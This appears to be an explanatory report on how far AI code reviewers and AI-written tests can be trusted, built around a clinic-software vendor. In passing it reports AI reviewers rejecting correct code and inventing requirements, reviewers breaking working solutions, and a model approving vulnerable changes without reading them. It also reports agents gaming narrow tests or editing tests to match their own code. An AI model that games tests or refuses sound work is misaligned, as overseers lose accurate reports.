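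Opus 5 found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed. The second figure is the best evidence so far that an AI reviewer adds to human review. The researchers calculate that people and Opus 5 together would catch 82.1% of the bugs, against 50% for people alone, but both figures depend on their choice of a sample in which people had caught half the bugs.

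The clinic vendor should expect lower performance. When the researchers repeated the test on 800 bugs from two very large private repositories at one company, performance fell by up to 25.5%. In the open-source projects, 46% of the bugs were visible in the diff itself, compared with 23% in the private repositories. Finding the others required knowing the project, reading other files or running the program. This difference in visibility explained only about a fifth of the gap, and the models' unfamiliarity with private code may explain some of the rest. Customer copies are also private, though much smaller than those repositories.

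Agents also did worse on large changes, changes that mixed several kinds of file, and bug fixes. The researchers suggest that a reviewer checking whether a fix works pays less attention to what else it might break. That would be a problem for a vendor whose agents spend much of their time fixing bugs.

In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested even newer models on 265 changes to widely used programs, including Firefox and OpenSSL. Nearly all of the changes had introduced a vulnerability, a defect that an attacker can exploit, and the rest were failed attempts to remove one. The projects had merged them all despite any review they received. Grok 4.6 found 78.1% of the vulnerabilities. GPT-6 sol, GLM 5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 each found about three-quarters, while the weakest of the eight models, MiniMax M3, found 32.5%.

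A comment counted only if it correctly explained the flaw. In 68% of the misses, the agent had commented on a file that contained the flaw but blamed something else. A person following up such a comment might notice the real problem, but a coding agent given it as an instruction would probably fix the wrong thing.

### Too many comments, and some of them wrong

In CRBugBench, a review by Opus 5 cost $2.97 on average, took just under ten minutes and produced about six comments. At those rates, the vendor would pay about $15,000 a week, or $30 per clinic, and receive more than 31,000 comments. At two minutes each, reading them would take over 1,000 hours, and the vendor's three reviewers have 60. Reading only the first comment on every change would still take 167 hours, and in the benchmark the first comment identified only 42% of the bugs.

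So most comments would have to go straight to another agent, which makes false alarms more dangerous. False alarms are hard to count, because a comment that matches no known defect may describe an unknown one. *OpenCodeReview* (2026), which presents a review tool of the same name, gives a rough idea. In one configuration, Claude Code made 4,580 comments on 200 pull requests, about 23 each. It found 28.9% of the known defects, but only 7.23% of its comments were correct by the benchmark's standard. OpenCodeReview discards comments that the diff contradicts. In its best configuration, 33.9% of its comments were correct by the same standard, but it found only 20.0% of the known defects.

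AI reviewers also reject code that works, which Jin and Chen (2026) call overcorrection in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* They gave five models more than 700 short programming tasks, each with a correct and a faulty solution, and asked whether the code met the requirement. On one set of tasks, GPT-4o rejected 36% of the correct solutions when asked only for a yes or no, 74% when it also had to explain its answer, and 88% when it had to supply a fix as well. It accepted almost no faulty code under the two longer prompts, so they made it stricter but not much better at telling good code from bad. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rejection rate varied less between prompts, but it rejected more than half of the correct solutions on that set under every prompt.

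The models most often claimed a logic error, frequently without giving an input that would fail. They also invented requirements. These are older models, and none could run the code. But a coding agent that repairs whatever a reviewer reports needs explanations and fixes, which made the problem worse for GPT-4o.

Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the damage with newer models in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each wrote solutions to 116 programming problems. Each model then reviewed its own solutions and the other's, and submitted a final version without running any code.

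| Writer | Reviewer | Correct before review | Correct after review | Solutions fixed | Solutions broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 26 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% | 21 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 91.4% | 82.8% | 3 | 13 |

Review helped the weaker writer and was useless or harmful for the stronger one. Claude's solutions contained few errors, so GPT-5.5 had more chances as a reviewer to break working code than to fix mistakes. In the examples the researchers read, helpful reviewers repaired one small flaw, while harmful ones often replaced a working method with a new one. The prompt may have encouraged these replacements by requiring the reviewer to submit a complete program even if it had no objection. A vendor could avoid much of the damage by letting the reviewer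 comment but not edit, and by rerunning the tests after every repair.

### Reviewers in everyday use

Evidence from working projects is less encouraging than the benchmarks. *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (2026) analyses 1.02 million reviewed pull requests from 207 GitHub projects that moved from human review to language-model reviewers and then to agents. Reviews involving agents tended to reach a decision sooner, both in projects that adopted AI gradually and in those that adopted agents rapidly, but without a matching improvement in review quality. Some of the speed may be because projects gave agents easier changes.

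Yang, He and colleagues summarise two smaller studies. In a controlled experiment, expert developers who received AI-written reviews found more minor problems but no additional serious ones, and saved no time. In an industrial study of 4,335 pull requests, developers acted on many of the automated comments, but pull requests took longer to close on average.

Older models may account for part of the contrast with CRBugBench. Also, every change in the benchmark contains a bug, while most ordinary changes probably don't. An AI reviewer in daily use therefore has many more opportunities to raise false alarms, and people who have dismissed several may not read the next comment closely.

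### Do two reviewers make the same mistakes?

Adding a second reviewer helps only if it catches defects that the first one misses. Suppose two reviewers each catch a third of all defects. If their misses are independent, the second catches a third of what the first left behind, so together they catch 1/3 + (1/3 × 2/3) = 5/9, or about 56%. If they have identical blind spots, the second finds nothing new, and together they still catch only a third. Such shared blind spots are an example of common-mode failure, in which supposedly independent parts or checkers share a fault because they have a common source.

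The best-known experiment on the subject tested programs rather than reviewers. In the 1970s, computer scientists proposed having separate teams write the same program, then running all the versions and taking the majority output. This protects against errors only if the teams make different ones. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the idea in 1986 with 27 versions of a missile-defence program, which students at two American universities had written separately from the same specification. They ran every version on a million random inputs. Six versions never failed, and each of the others was right more than 99% of the time. But students who had worked separately still got some of the same difficult cases wrong. At least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, far more than would be expected if the failures were independent.

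AI reviewers also tend to miss the same flaws. The four best models in the security test of Yang, Yang and colleagues came from four different companies. If their misses had been independent, all four would have missed only about one of the 265 vulnerabilities. They all missed 24, and adding the other four models reduced that only to 23. Some flaws are harder for any reviewer to find, which is enough to make misses coincide even if the models have nothing else in common.

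More searching can uncover some of the vulnerabilities that every reviewer missed. Anthropic's Defending Code, a program that directs a model through a security review, found six of the 22 it finished checking, at about ten times the usual cost. Each report that identified one of the six listed more than a dozen findings. OpenAI's Codex Security, by contrast, lowered its model's detection rate by 8.3 percentage points, mostly because the model more often reported nothing.

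*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared pairs of AI reviewers on 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6 (ten of code, ten tutorials and ten presentation scripts) with 150 planted errors. Two separate reviews by Claude together found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7%. The Claude and GPT-5.4 reviews found 37% and 43% on their own, so together they would have found 64% if their misses had been independent.

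A second model helped, but less than it would have if the reviews had been independent. GPT-5.4 may simply have been the better reviewer, since two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the mixed pair, and that small difference could be due to chance. Song's experiment is small, and its automatic matching may have credited some reviews wrongly. On code alone, Claude scored slightly higher than GPT-5.4 when reviewing its own work.

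Shared blind spots matter more for a vendor with 500 copies. If a coding agent puts the same flaw into 200 of them and one model reviews each copy, the vendor gets fewer than 200 independent chances of finding it. It still gets more than one, because separate reviews by the same model differ. In Song's data, two Claude reviews shared about half of their combined findings. One detection would be enough if the vendor then searched the other copies for the flaw.

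### Can a model catch its own vulnerabilities?

The most extreme case of a common source is a model reviewing its own code. In *Broken by Default*, Blain and Noiseux (2026) asked five models to check code they had written themselves for security problems. The test used 89 pieces of code in total, each with a vulnerability proved by a solver, a program that found a specific input that would trigger the fault. The models recognised 70 of the 89 (78.7%). GPT-4o recognised two-thirds of its own, and Mistral Large recognised all 17 of its own.

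A model can identify a pattern as dangerous and still write it. Telling models to write secure code reduced the share of vulnerable programs only from 64.8% to 60.8%. A separate review, even by the same model, would apparently have caught many more vulnerable programs than the instruction prevented.

The 78.7% is weak evidence of how well models review everyday code, though. Every program in the self-review test was vulnerable, so a model that called all code unsafe would have scored 100%. Jin and Chen's results suggest that some models have this tendency. The models were also told to look for security problems, and the programs were short. Blain and Noiseux used older models, and they founded the company whose analysis tool identified the vulnerabilities.

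### Airbnb's own vulnerabilities

Public benchmarks contain few of the mistakes that are peculiar to one company. *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri, 2026) uses vulnerabilities that the authors' employer, Airbnb, had confirmed and fixed. Outside researchers, hired testers and Airbnb's engineers had reported them. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri were able to trace 40 of these to the pull requests that introduced them. They gave those pull requests to three models, with the same instructions that Airbnb's reviewer uses on real changes. GPT-5.5 found 52.5% of the vulnerabilities, Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 32.5% and Claude Opus 4.7 found 17.5%.

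Opus 4.7 did so badly partly because it opened no files and reported nothing on 12 of the 40 changes. These were mostly small changes, such as a new setting or one altered parameter, which can remove a permission check without looking dangerous. The models were also instructed to miss a theoretical problem rather than raise a false alarm. In an audit of the repository, with different instructions and a slightly larger set of vulnerabilities, Opus 4.7 found 36.7% and Sonnet 71.4%.

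All three models missed errors in business rules, known vulnerabilities in dependencies, and attacks that pass through several services. They also failed to notice when a program revealed data that only employees should see, because nothing in the code marked the data as private. A reviewer of the clinics' software would have the same difficulty with a change that showed doctors' notes to receptionists, unless somebody had written down who may see what. A second model wouldn't help, since it would lack the same information.

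The test covered 40 changes and ran each model once, so only the gap between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 is clearly more than chance. GPT-5.5 also judged the findings, including its own. But the vendor could copy the method, because any company that links its vulnerability reports to the changes that fixed them can test a reviewer on the company's past mistakes.

### Monperrus's case against mandatory human review

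Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, argues that agents should take over most reviewing and that they can serve every purpose of code review more cheaply, including spreading knowledge. He argues that having agents write code that people must approve is a dead end. People can't keep up, and they approve code because it looks right and passes its tests, so their approval offers only an illusion of safety. Review takes 10% to 15% of developers' working hours at large organisations, and that time becomes less useful as agents catch more of the defects. He would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new architecture, and regulated code for which a named person must answer.

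CRBugBench supports the claim about defects better than Monperrus's own evidence does. He relies heavily on SWE-bench, where agents resolve more than 80% of the tasks, but those agents start with a description of the bug, while a reviewer has to notice bugs that nobody has reported. In CRBugBench, Opus 5 found 64% of the bugs that human reviewers had missed, which strongly supports using AI reviewers. But it missed a fifth of the bugs that people had caught, and people were better at spotting code that would be hard to maintain. People who read changes properly would therefore still add something, though less each year, since Opus 4.6 had missed twice as many of the bugs that people caught.

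Monperrus has less to offer on spreading knowledge. Agents can write an explanation of every change, but the vendor's three reviewers would then have 5,000 explanations a week to read. He accepts that teams could lose informal conversation and suggests replacing it with pair programming and mentoring, but people wouldn't learn much about the 500 copies from either.

Monperrus is right that mandatory human review doesn't scale, and the vendor certainly couldn't staff it. But his claim that human review provides no genuine assurance goes too far, since people caught half the bugs in CRBugBench before they were merged. That half reflects the benchmark's design, so it doesn't measure how often reviewers succeed. Those reviewers also weren't all facing large volumes of agent-written code, and a tired reviewer who skims may well provide little assurance.

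An agent can give different results when it reviews the same input again, although he also describes agents' reviews as deterministic. In Song's experiment, three rounds of review by the same model matched 56, 37 and 29 of the 150 planted errors. A clean review may therefore mean only that the reviewer missed a defect this time.

Monperrus responds to the objection that agents miss defects by proposing that several different agents review each change and that all of them must approve it. Different agents can still miss the same defects, as the four best models did with the 24 vulnerabilities. Requiring every agent's approval also increases false alarms. If three reviewers each independently rejected 10% of sound changes, together they would block 27% of them, which could mean more than 1,300 changes a week for the vendor.

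He acknowledges that a model may overlook the same vulnerabilities it tends to write, and recommends specialised security reviewers. Defending Code and Codex Security show that specialisation can help or hurt, so a vendor would have to test the particular product. He has no full answer to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions for the reviewing agent in the code. Human reviewers don't have this weakness. He argues that decisions about architecture and ethics belong in design documents, requirements and later monitoring. That is reasonable for one product, but the vendor would need to keep such documents accurate for hundreds of copies.

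Monperrus's proposal depends most on knowing when to call a person. He would do this when an agent is uncertain or a change crosses a risk threshold, and he wants reviewers trained to admit what they don't know. The misses so far give little reason to rely on agents to recognize their own uncertainty. Many confidently described the wrong problem, and Opus 4.7 approved some of Airbnb's vulnerable changes without opening a file. A fixed rule would be safer, such as requiring a person to approve any change to the code that controls access to patient records. The rule shouldn't exempt small changes, because some of those Opus 4.7 approved were a single line long.

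## How reliable are the tests that agents write?

AI reviewers mostly judge a change by reading it, whereas a test runs the code and either passes or fails. Tests are easy to repeat across 500 copies, and human reviewers already rely on them. Two-thirds of the people in Rahman's survey said they wait for automated checks to pass before they look at an AI-written change. But a pass is weaker evidence that the code works when the same agent wrote both the code and the tests.

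A passing test shows only that the program did what the test's author expected in one situation. The program could still fail in others, and the author's expectation could be wrong. A test oracle is whatever decides whether a result is correct, and the difficulty of finding a reliable one is called the test oracle problem. Anyone can check whether a program has sorted a list of names, but checking whether it has refunded the right amount requires knowing the clinic's policy, which an agent can't work out from the code.

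### A misread refund rule

Suppose the Leeds clinic takes a £20 deposit for each appointment and asks the vendor to return it to patients who cancel at least two working days ahead. The coding agent takes this to mean 48 hours and writes:

```python
def refund(deposit, hours_notice):
    if hours_notice >= 48:
        return deposit
    return 0
```

It then writes a test. Each `assert` line fails unless the statement after it is true.

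```python
def test_refund():
    assert refund(20, 48) == 20
    assert refund(20, 47) == 0
```

The test passes. Later, a patient with an appointment at 10 a.m. on Monday cancels at 9 a.m. on Saturday. The program counts 49 hours' notice and returns the £20 deposit. The clinic's rule doesn't count weekends, so the clinic should have kept the deposit.

More tests from the same agent probably wouldn't help, because it would work out the expected results from the same misreading, and the tests would share the code's error. The function also doesn't receive the date, so no test of the function alone could check the real rule.

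### Coverage and mutation scores

Programmers have two common ways to measure how thorough a set of tests is. Code coverage is the share of the code that the tests run. Line coverage counts lines, while branch coverage counts the possible outcomes of each decision, such as both answers to "was there at least 48 hours' notice?" The test above reaches 100% on both measures, and so does this one:

```python
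def test_refund_runs():
    refund(20, 48)
    refund(20, 47)
```

This test runs every line but doesn't check the results, so it would still pass if the function returned a million pounds. It would fail only if the program crashed.

Mutation testing exposes tests like this. A tool plants a small fault in the program, such as changing `>=` to `>`, and runs the tests to see whether any fail. It then restores the code and tries another fault. Programmers call each altered version a mutant. The mutation score is the number of planted faults that the tests detect, divided by the number that change the program's behaviour.

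Some planted faults don't change how the program behaves, so no test can detect them. For example, if notice always comes in whole hours, `>= 48` and `> 47` give the same result. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (Kiele, Saad and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that 5% to 20% of mutants are like this. No general method can identify them all, so in practice a mutation score is approximate.

Suppose a tool changes `>=` to `>`, 48 to 49, `return deposit` to `return 0`, and `return 0` to `return 1`. The first refund test detects all four faults, for a mutation score of 100%, while the second detects none and scores zero. The score distinguishes the strict test from the empty one, but the strict test still enforces the wrong refund rule. A high mutation score means that the tests detect changes to the program's present behaviour, whether or not that behaviour is right.

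### Do the scores predict real bugs?

In *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) examined more than 100,000 tests that 11 models wrote for 318 methods (small units of code). The methods come from Defects4J, a collection of real bugs in open-source Java projects. Each method has a faulty and a fixed version, and a test counts as finding the bug if it fails on the faulty version and passes on the fixed one.

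When the models wrote their tests from the fixed code, those whose tests had higher average branch coverage or mutation scores also tended to find more bugs. Each score had a correlation of 0.86 with the share of bugs found, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. There were only 13 data points, including separate results with and without extended reasoning for two of the models. Earlier studies of mostly human-written tests had found that such correlations largely disappeared when researchers compared test suites of the same size. Here, the number of tests made little difference to the correlations.

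However, the correlations were weak among tests written by the same model. The clinic vendor would probably use one agent for all 500 copies, so it could use the scores to choose that agent, but they would be a poor guide to which clinics have weak tests.

The scores were least useful when the models wrote tests from the faulty code. Coverage was then only weakly related to whether the tests found the bug, even in comparisons between models. Mutation testing couldn't be used, because it starts from a set of tests that pass. A test that exposes an existing bug fails, so the tool would have to exclude it before planting any faults. A vendor checking an agent's new code faces the same problem, because it doesn't yet know whether the code is right.

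In *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026) studied a case closer to the vendor's, in which models wrote both the code and the tests. Five mostly small models produced 233,300 solutions to short Python tasks, half of them from instructions that other researchers had made vague, incomplete or otherwise defective. Of these solutions, 73,785 were faulty. Hamidi and colleagues discarded the faults that were easy to expose and kept those hardest to expose from each model for each task, 6,066 in all.

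They then distinguished between triggering a fault and detecting it. A test triggers a fault if its input makes the program give a wrong answer, and detects the fault only if the test also fails. Suites chosen to maximise coverage or mutation score triggered 32% to 39% of the faults but detected only 1% to 2%. In most cases where a fault was triggered but not detected, the wrong answer was available to the test, which accepted it.

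A vendor should expect a detection rate far above 1% to 2% for ordinary faults, because the researchers deliberately kept the hardest ones. The gap between how many faults the tests triggered and how many they detected is more informative. Running more of the code would do little to close that gap, because the tests already reached many of the faults but had the wrong expected results.

### Why models write tests that confirm bugs

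*Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) uses the same 318 methods to measure how far faulty code misleads a test writer. When models worked from the fixed code, 0.46% of their tests confirmed the bug, meaning that they passed on the faulty version and failed on the fixed one. When models worked from the faulty code, that share rose to 3.84%, and the share of tests that found the bug fell from 8.51% to 2.98%.

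One of these methods compares two pieces of text. The faulty version treated two copies of "abc" as different if the program stored them in different formats. A model that saw this version wrote a test requiring the copies to be different, which would fail once someone fixed the bug.

Better models may not solve this by themselves. The models that wrote the most bug-finding tests from correct code also tended to write the most bug-confirming tests from faulty code. This is partly because some models write more tests of every kind, but the pattern remained strong when the researchers compared percentages rather than counts. However, all 11 models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be less likely to write tests that confirm bugs.

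Test-writing tools make the problem worse by treating the existing code as correct. When a new test fails, the tool asks the model to repair the test, and discards it if the repairs don't work. Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, studied how this affects later versions of a program. They planted faults in 145 past pull requests from SciPy, Qiskit and pandas, three large Python projects. They kept only faults that the project's own tests missed and that some other test could detect, then had Claude Haiku 4.5 write tests for the changed code.

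Between 8% and 17% of the resulting tests confirmed the planted fault, depending on the project, and only 2.4% to 4.8% revealed it. An ordinary tool would have discarded the revealing tests because they failed. Most of the other tests either passed on both versions or failed on both.

Discarding failing tests is practical because many fail when the test itself is wrong, and a vendor that sent every failure to a person would create a lot of work. *How well LLM-based test generation techniques perform with newer LLM versions?* (Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis, 2026) found that almost 43% of the tests generated by older models didn't pass. In the data from Charoosaei and colleagues, 5,389 tests still failed after the model had tried to repair them, and only 626 of these (12%) had found the planted fault. The proportion would be even lower in everyday use, because every program in the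 experiment had a fault to find.

Tests that treat a fault as correct behavior also tend to last. Charoosaei and colleagues followed 2,480 pairs of faults and tests through up to 49 later pull requests. By the end, 83% to 91% of the tests still enforced the fault, and nearly all the rest dropped out because someone had rewritten the faulty code. Only seven tests began to detect the fault. The researchers put each fault back into every later version and assumed that nobody corrected the tests, so they showed only that ordinary development rarely removes such tests by accident. They also used artificial faults and a single small model. Anyone who fixes one of these faults will see a test fail and may conclude that the fix is wrong.

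### Taking expected results from the specification

The obvious remedy is to write tests from a specification, a description of what the program should do, without showing the test writer the code. *On the risk of coding before testing* compared the two approaches on faulty programs that models had written. Charoosaei and colleagues summarise its result as fault detection of 25% normally and about 14% when the tests came from faulty code.

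Code often has no written specification, so in their misguidance experiment Zhao and colleagues tried having a model reconstruct one. The model read the faulty code, described what the method was meant to do, and then wrote tests from that description without seeing the method's body. In a more demanding version, the model looked for likely mistakes before writing the description. The table gives averages across the models, out of 318 methods.

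| What the test writer saw | Methods whose bug a test found | Methods with a test that confirmed the bug |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty code | 45 | 62 |
| Faulty code and description | 52 | 61 |
| Neither | 55 | 29 |
| Description only | 73 | 48 |
| Description written after looking for mistakes | 87 | 42 |

Hiding the code was essential, since adding a description beside it achieved little. This approach required only one more call to the model for each method, and with the more demanding prompt, the share of tests that failed on both versions rose only from about 16% to 18%. But even the best approach missed nearly three-quarters of the bugs.

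A model can often guess what a programmer intended from a method's name and the surrounding code. Two people checked the descriptions that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote with the more demanding prompt and found that 62% described the correct behaviour, while 15% preserved the bug. A model couldn't guess the intent behind the Leeds refunds this way, because nothing in the code suggests that the clinic meant working days. The test writer would need the clinic's original request, so the vendor would have to keep these requests and make sure they were clear enough to write tests from.

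Even a written specification isn't always enough to make a model's tests reliable. Hamidi and colleagues gave models the task description and inputs already known to trigger a fault, hid the code, and asked for the expected results. For suites chosen by mutation score, fault detection rose by about 6.6 percentage points on average, and the best result was just under 30%. Suites chosen by coverage didn't improve. The researchers say this is because the new expected results don't change which code a test runs. That explains why coverage stayed the same, but more accurate expectations should have caught more faults there too, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

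### Feeding missed faults back to the test writer

Another remedy is to improve the tests with mutation testing. A tool plants faults in the code, and a model writes new tests to catch those the existing tests missed. Meta helped develop this approach. Its TestGen-LLM system, published in 2024, kept a generated test only if it built, passed reliably and increased coverage. A later system, ACH, used the same model to plant faults related to a particular concern, judge whether they changed the program's behaviour, and write tests that caught them.

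In *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code*, Otterson (2026) measured the effect of telling a model which faults its tests had missed. The experiment's design was public before it began. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote tests for part of each of four Python programs. In a second call, the same model received the faults those tests had missed and wrote tests for them, for up to four rounds. Otterson ran this process five times per program. The added tests caught 78% of the missed faults on average (95% interval: 59% to 94%), but program averages ranged from 50% to 99%.

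Each additional fault detected cost 2.4 cents. When GPT-5.6 Terra wrote the extra tests, the cost was 0.4 cents and the detection rate was higher. However, more than half of GPT's lead in faults detected came from one run in which one of Claude's replies broke a formatting rule and the next hit a length limit. A length limit had also given GPT a very large false advantage in Otterson's previous experiment, which is a good reason to be careful when comparing models.

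The extra rounds cost between $0.10 and $0.56 per program part. If each of the 5,000 weekly changes affected one part of a similar size, running the rounds on all of them would cost roughly $500 to $2,800 a week, which is a small sum for the vendor. Running the tests against every planted fault would take more computing time. Kiele and colleagues reduce the number of faults needed by showing a model the existing tests and asking it for a fault they would miss. On one set of short programming problems, 87.7% of the resulting faults were real and missed by the existing tests, compared with 4.4% from a standard tool. Those problems had fewer than eight tests each on average, so gaps were probably easier to find than they would be in a mature program.

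Feedback of this kind can't correct a mistaken expectation. Otterson's system removes any new test that fails on the existing code, so it would remove any test showing that the Leeds refund rule is wrong. It would keep only tests that enforce the 48 hours more strictly. Using the system makes more sense after someone has confirmed the behaviour with the clinic, because the tests would then protect a correct rule from the next ten changes that week.

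### Testing general rules

An ordinary test checks one example. A property-based test checks a rule that should hold for every valid input, by using a program to generate many inputs and look for one that breaks it. For the clinic, a rule might be that a refund never exceeds the deposit, or that cancelling earlier never reduces the refund.

The misread refund code satisfies both of these rules. But the clinic's request also implies that moving a cancellation from Saturday to Sunday should never change the refund, and the code breaks that rule. For the appointment on Monday at 10 a.m., the program refunds a patient who cancels at 9 a.m. on Saturday but not one who cancels at 9 a.m. on Sunday. A test of this rule would have to run the whole cancellation process, because the refund function receives only the number of hours. An agent that had already read the request as 48 hours would be unlikely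 to think of the rule, but another agent working from the original wording might.

Agents have found real bugs with property-based tests. In *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026) tried two such systems on ten programs, including the database PostgreSQL and the machine-learning library PyTorch. They filed 180 bug reports, 44 of which duplicated other people's reports. Maintainers have confirmed 65 of the remaining 136 and fixed 23. The unconfirmed reports may include false alarms, which would take time to investigate.

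Agents do much better when they have good documentation. *PBT-Bench* (2026) contains 100 problems from 40 Python libraries, with planted faults that the libraries' own tests miss but that tests based on the documentation can expose. The best agent found 83% of the faults. Prompting specifically for property-based tests lowered one model's result by 8 percentage points and raised another's by 42, so a vendor would need to try it with its own agent. Different combinations of models and prompts missed different faults, and 16 combinations together found 99.5%. Several test writers may therefore cover one another's gaps better than the AI reviewers that all missed the same 24 vulnerabilities, at least where the documentation is clear.

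*Spec-Driven PBT* (2026) describes an agent designed to avoid copying the code's mistakes. It first writes rules in plain language from the specification, then reads the code only to find inputs or sequences of actions that might break them. A vendor would benefit from using both these tests and tests derived from the code, because the first kind tended to examine what users do, such as several people acting in an unusual order, while the second tried awkward inputs on individual routines.

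The agent also keeps its list of rules, so a reviewer can see what it tested without reading the program or the tests. This could be more useful to the clinic vendor than a higher detection rate. A receptionist who couldn't review the refund function could still say whether "patients who cancel 48 hours ahead get their deposit back" is the clinic's policy.

### When customer copies inherit tests

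These studies all tested single codebases, so applying them to customer copies requires some guesswork. Suppose the vendor corrects the refund rule in the Leeds clinic's program, then copies that program for a clinic in York. York returns deposits only to patients who cancel at least a week ahead, but nobody has told the agent. The inherited tests still pass, and their coverage and mutation scores are as high as before, because both the program and its tests follow the Leeds policy.

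When York asks for its own rule, the agent changes the code and the inherited test fails, so the agent should update the test. But another agent, working on something unrelated, might break York's refund rule by accident and update the test to match. Both pull requests change the code and a test, and all the tests pass, so a reviewer who looked only at the test results couldn't tell them apart. Most of the agents' changes to tests that Agarwal and colleagues counted had no human reviewer.

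The vendor could make this harder by separating the tests for the shared core from those for each clinic's rules. Agents working on a customer's copy would not be allowed to edit the shared tests. To change an expected result in a clinic's own tests, they would have to cite a request from that clinic, and a person would check the change against the request. If one change in twenty altered an expected result, there would be 250 checks a week. At five minutes each, they would take about 21 of the three reviewers' 60 hours.

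Errors in the shared tests would still cause problems in every copy. If a test enforced a fault, correcting the fault would make that test fail in all 500 copies, and agents handling the failures separately might undo the correction in some of them. Locking the tests also doesn't stop an agent from writing code that works for the examples it can see and little else, so the software company StrongDM hides some of its checks from the agents that build its programs.

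## Can checks hidden from the builder replace reading the code?

StrongDM makes software that controls which of a company's systems each employee can use. In July 2025, three of its people set out to build software without writing or reading any code themselves. They came to rely on hidden scenarios, which are checks of a program's behaviour that the agents building it can't see. If such checks work well enough, the clinic vendor wouldn't need to do the 2,500 hours of code reading that it can't manage.

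### How StrongDM's factory works

The team consisted of Jay Taylor, Navan Chauhan and Justin McCarthy, who was then the company's chief technology officer. McCarthy (2026), in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, calls their system a software factory. It works roughly like this:

1. People write a specification, which describes what the software should do and the constraints it must respect.
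2. Coding agents write the program, run it and repair it, with nobody directing them along the way.
3. Simulated users, which are also agents, work through scenarios. Each scenario describes something a user wants to do, from start to finish.
4. A language model judges whether each run would probably have satisfied the user.
5. The coding agents keep revising the program until the results are good enough. Nobody reviews the code.

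For the Leeds clinic, a scenario might describe a patient who cancels a Monday appointment on Saturday morning and should lose the deposit. The program with the misread refund rule would fail this scenario, even though it passed the test its builder wrote.

The team began with ordinary tests and found them inadequate. Agents sometimes passed a narrow test without doing the task it was meant to check, and an agent that can edit the tests can change them to match its code. The team often keeps its scenarios outside the codebase, which makes both harder. McCarthy compares this to how machine learning researchers hold back some data during training so they can test the model fairly afterwards.

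Ordinary tests were also too rigid for some of the team's software because its AI components may respond differently each time. So the team measures what it calls satisfaction, the fraction of runs across all scenarios that would probably satisfy the user. Suppose the vendor runs 50 scenarios 20 times each and the judge accepts 980 of the 1,000 runs, for a satisfaction of 98%. The 20 failures could be scattered across many scenarios, or the refund scenario could have failed every time, so a vendor would need the score for each scenario as well as the total. Running more scenarios would make the score more precise, but it wouldn't correct a judge that applied the refund rule incorrectly.

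### Replicas of Okta and Slack

StrongDM's programs depend on other companies' services, which limit how often a program can call them, and some charge for calls. The team therefore had agents build replicas of Okta (which manages logins), Slack, Jira, Google Docs, Google Drive and Google Sheets. With these it can run thousands of scenarios an hour, including failures that would be dangerous or impossible to cause in the real services.

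*How StrongDM's AI team build serious software without even looking at the code* (Willison, 2026) describes a demonstration from October 2025. As Willison understood it, the team gave agents a service's public documentation and had them build a replica that behaved the same way. Taylor later added that the agents had to make each replica fully compatible with the most popular client libraries, the packages other programs use to communicate with the real service. Without this requirement, an agent could misread the documentation in the same way when building the replica and the product. The two would work together, but the product would fail with the real service, such as Okta. The client libraries provide a check that is independent of the agents because they already work with the real service.

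The clinic vendor would need only one replica of its text-message service for all 500 copies, so the cost per clinic would be small. An error in the replica would affect the testing of every copy.

### What StrongDM has published, and what happened next

According to Willison, StrongDM published Attractor, the coding agent at the centre of the factory, as three specification documents with no code, for readers to give to their own coding agents. The team also released cxdb, a system for storing agents' conversations, with about 32,000 lines of code in three languages. Outsiders can inspect cxdb, but one program doesn't show how often the factory makes mistakes.

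McCarthy gives no figures for defects, outages or security flaws, and doesn't report how often the judge agrees with real users. A post on StrongDM's blog says validation has replaced code review, but it gives no results either. Willison was impressed by the demonstration but found it notable that the team was building security software this way. He also questioned the cost. McCarthy recommends spending at least $1,000 a day per engineer on AI models, or about $20,000 a month. For the vendor's team of three, that would be $60,000 a month, or only $120 per clinic. But the vendor might need to spend more per engineer than StrongDM did, because it has 500 versions of its product to test.

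Delinea (2026), which sells software for controlling access to sensitive systems, agreed to buy StrongDM on 15 January, three weeks before McCarthy's account appeared. It completed the purchase on 5 March (Ordman, 2026, *Delinea Completes StrongDM Acquisition to Secure AI Agents with Continuous Identity Authorization*). McCarthy has since left to run a company called Diffusion, which his profile on the conference site Sched describes as building software factories for "high-consequence settings".

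Two weeks after the purchase, Yubico (2026), a maker of physical security keys, announced a joint product with Delinea, StrongDM's new owner, for AI software factories. Before an agent takes a serious step, such as deploying a program to customers, a person has to approve it with a key, but doesn't have to read any code. Delinea evidently expects customers to want proof that a human approved what a factory does, though the announcement doesn't mean that StrongDM's own team changed its rules.

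### Robert C. Martin stops reading

Robert C. Martin wrote *Clean Code*, a well-known book about making programs easy for people to read. On 23 July 2026 he announced that he no longer read any of his agents' code, saying this was the only way to benefit from their productivity. Seemann (2026) quotes the full statement in *Releasing AI-generated software*. Martin instead surrounded his agents with "extreme constraints", including several kinds of test, mutation testing and quality metrics, and said this gave him very high confidence in the code.

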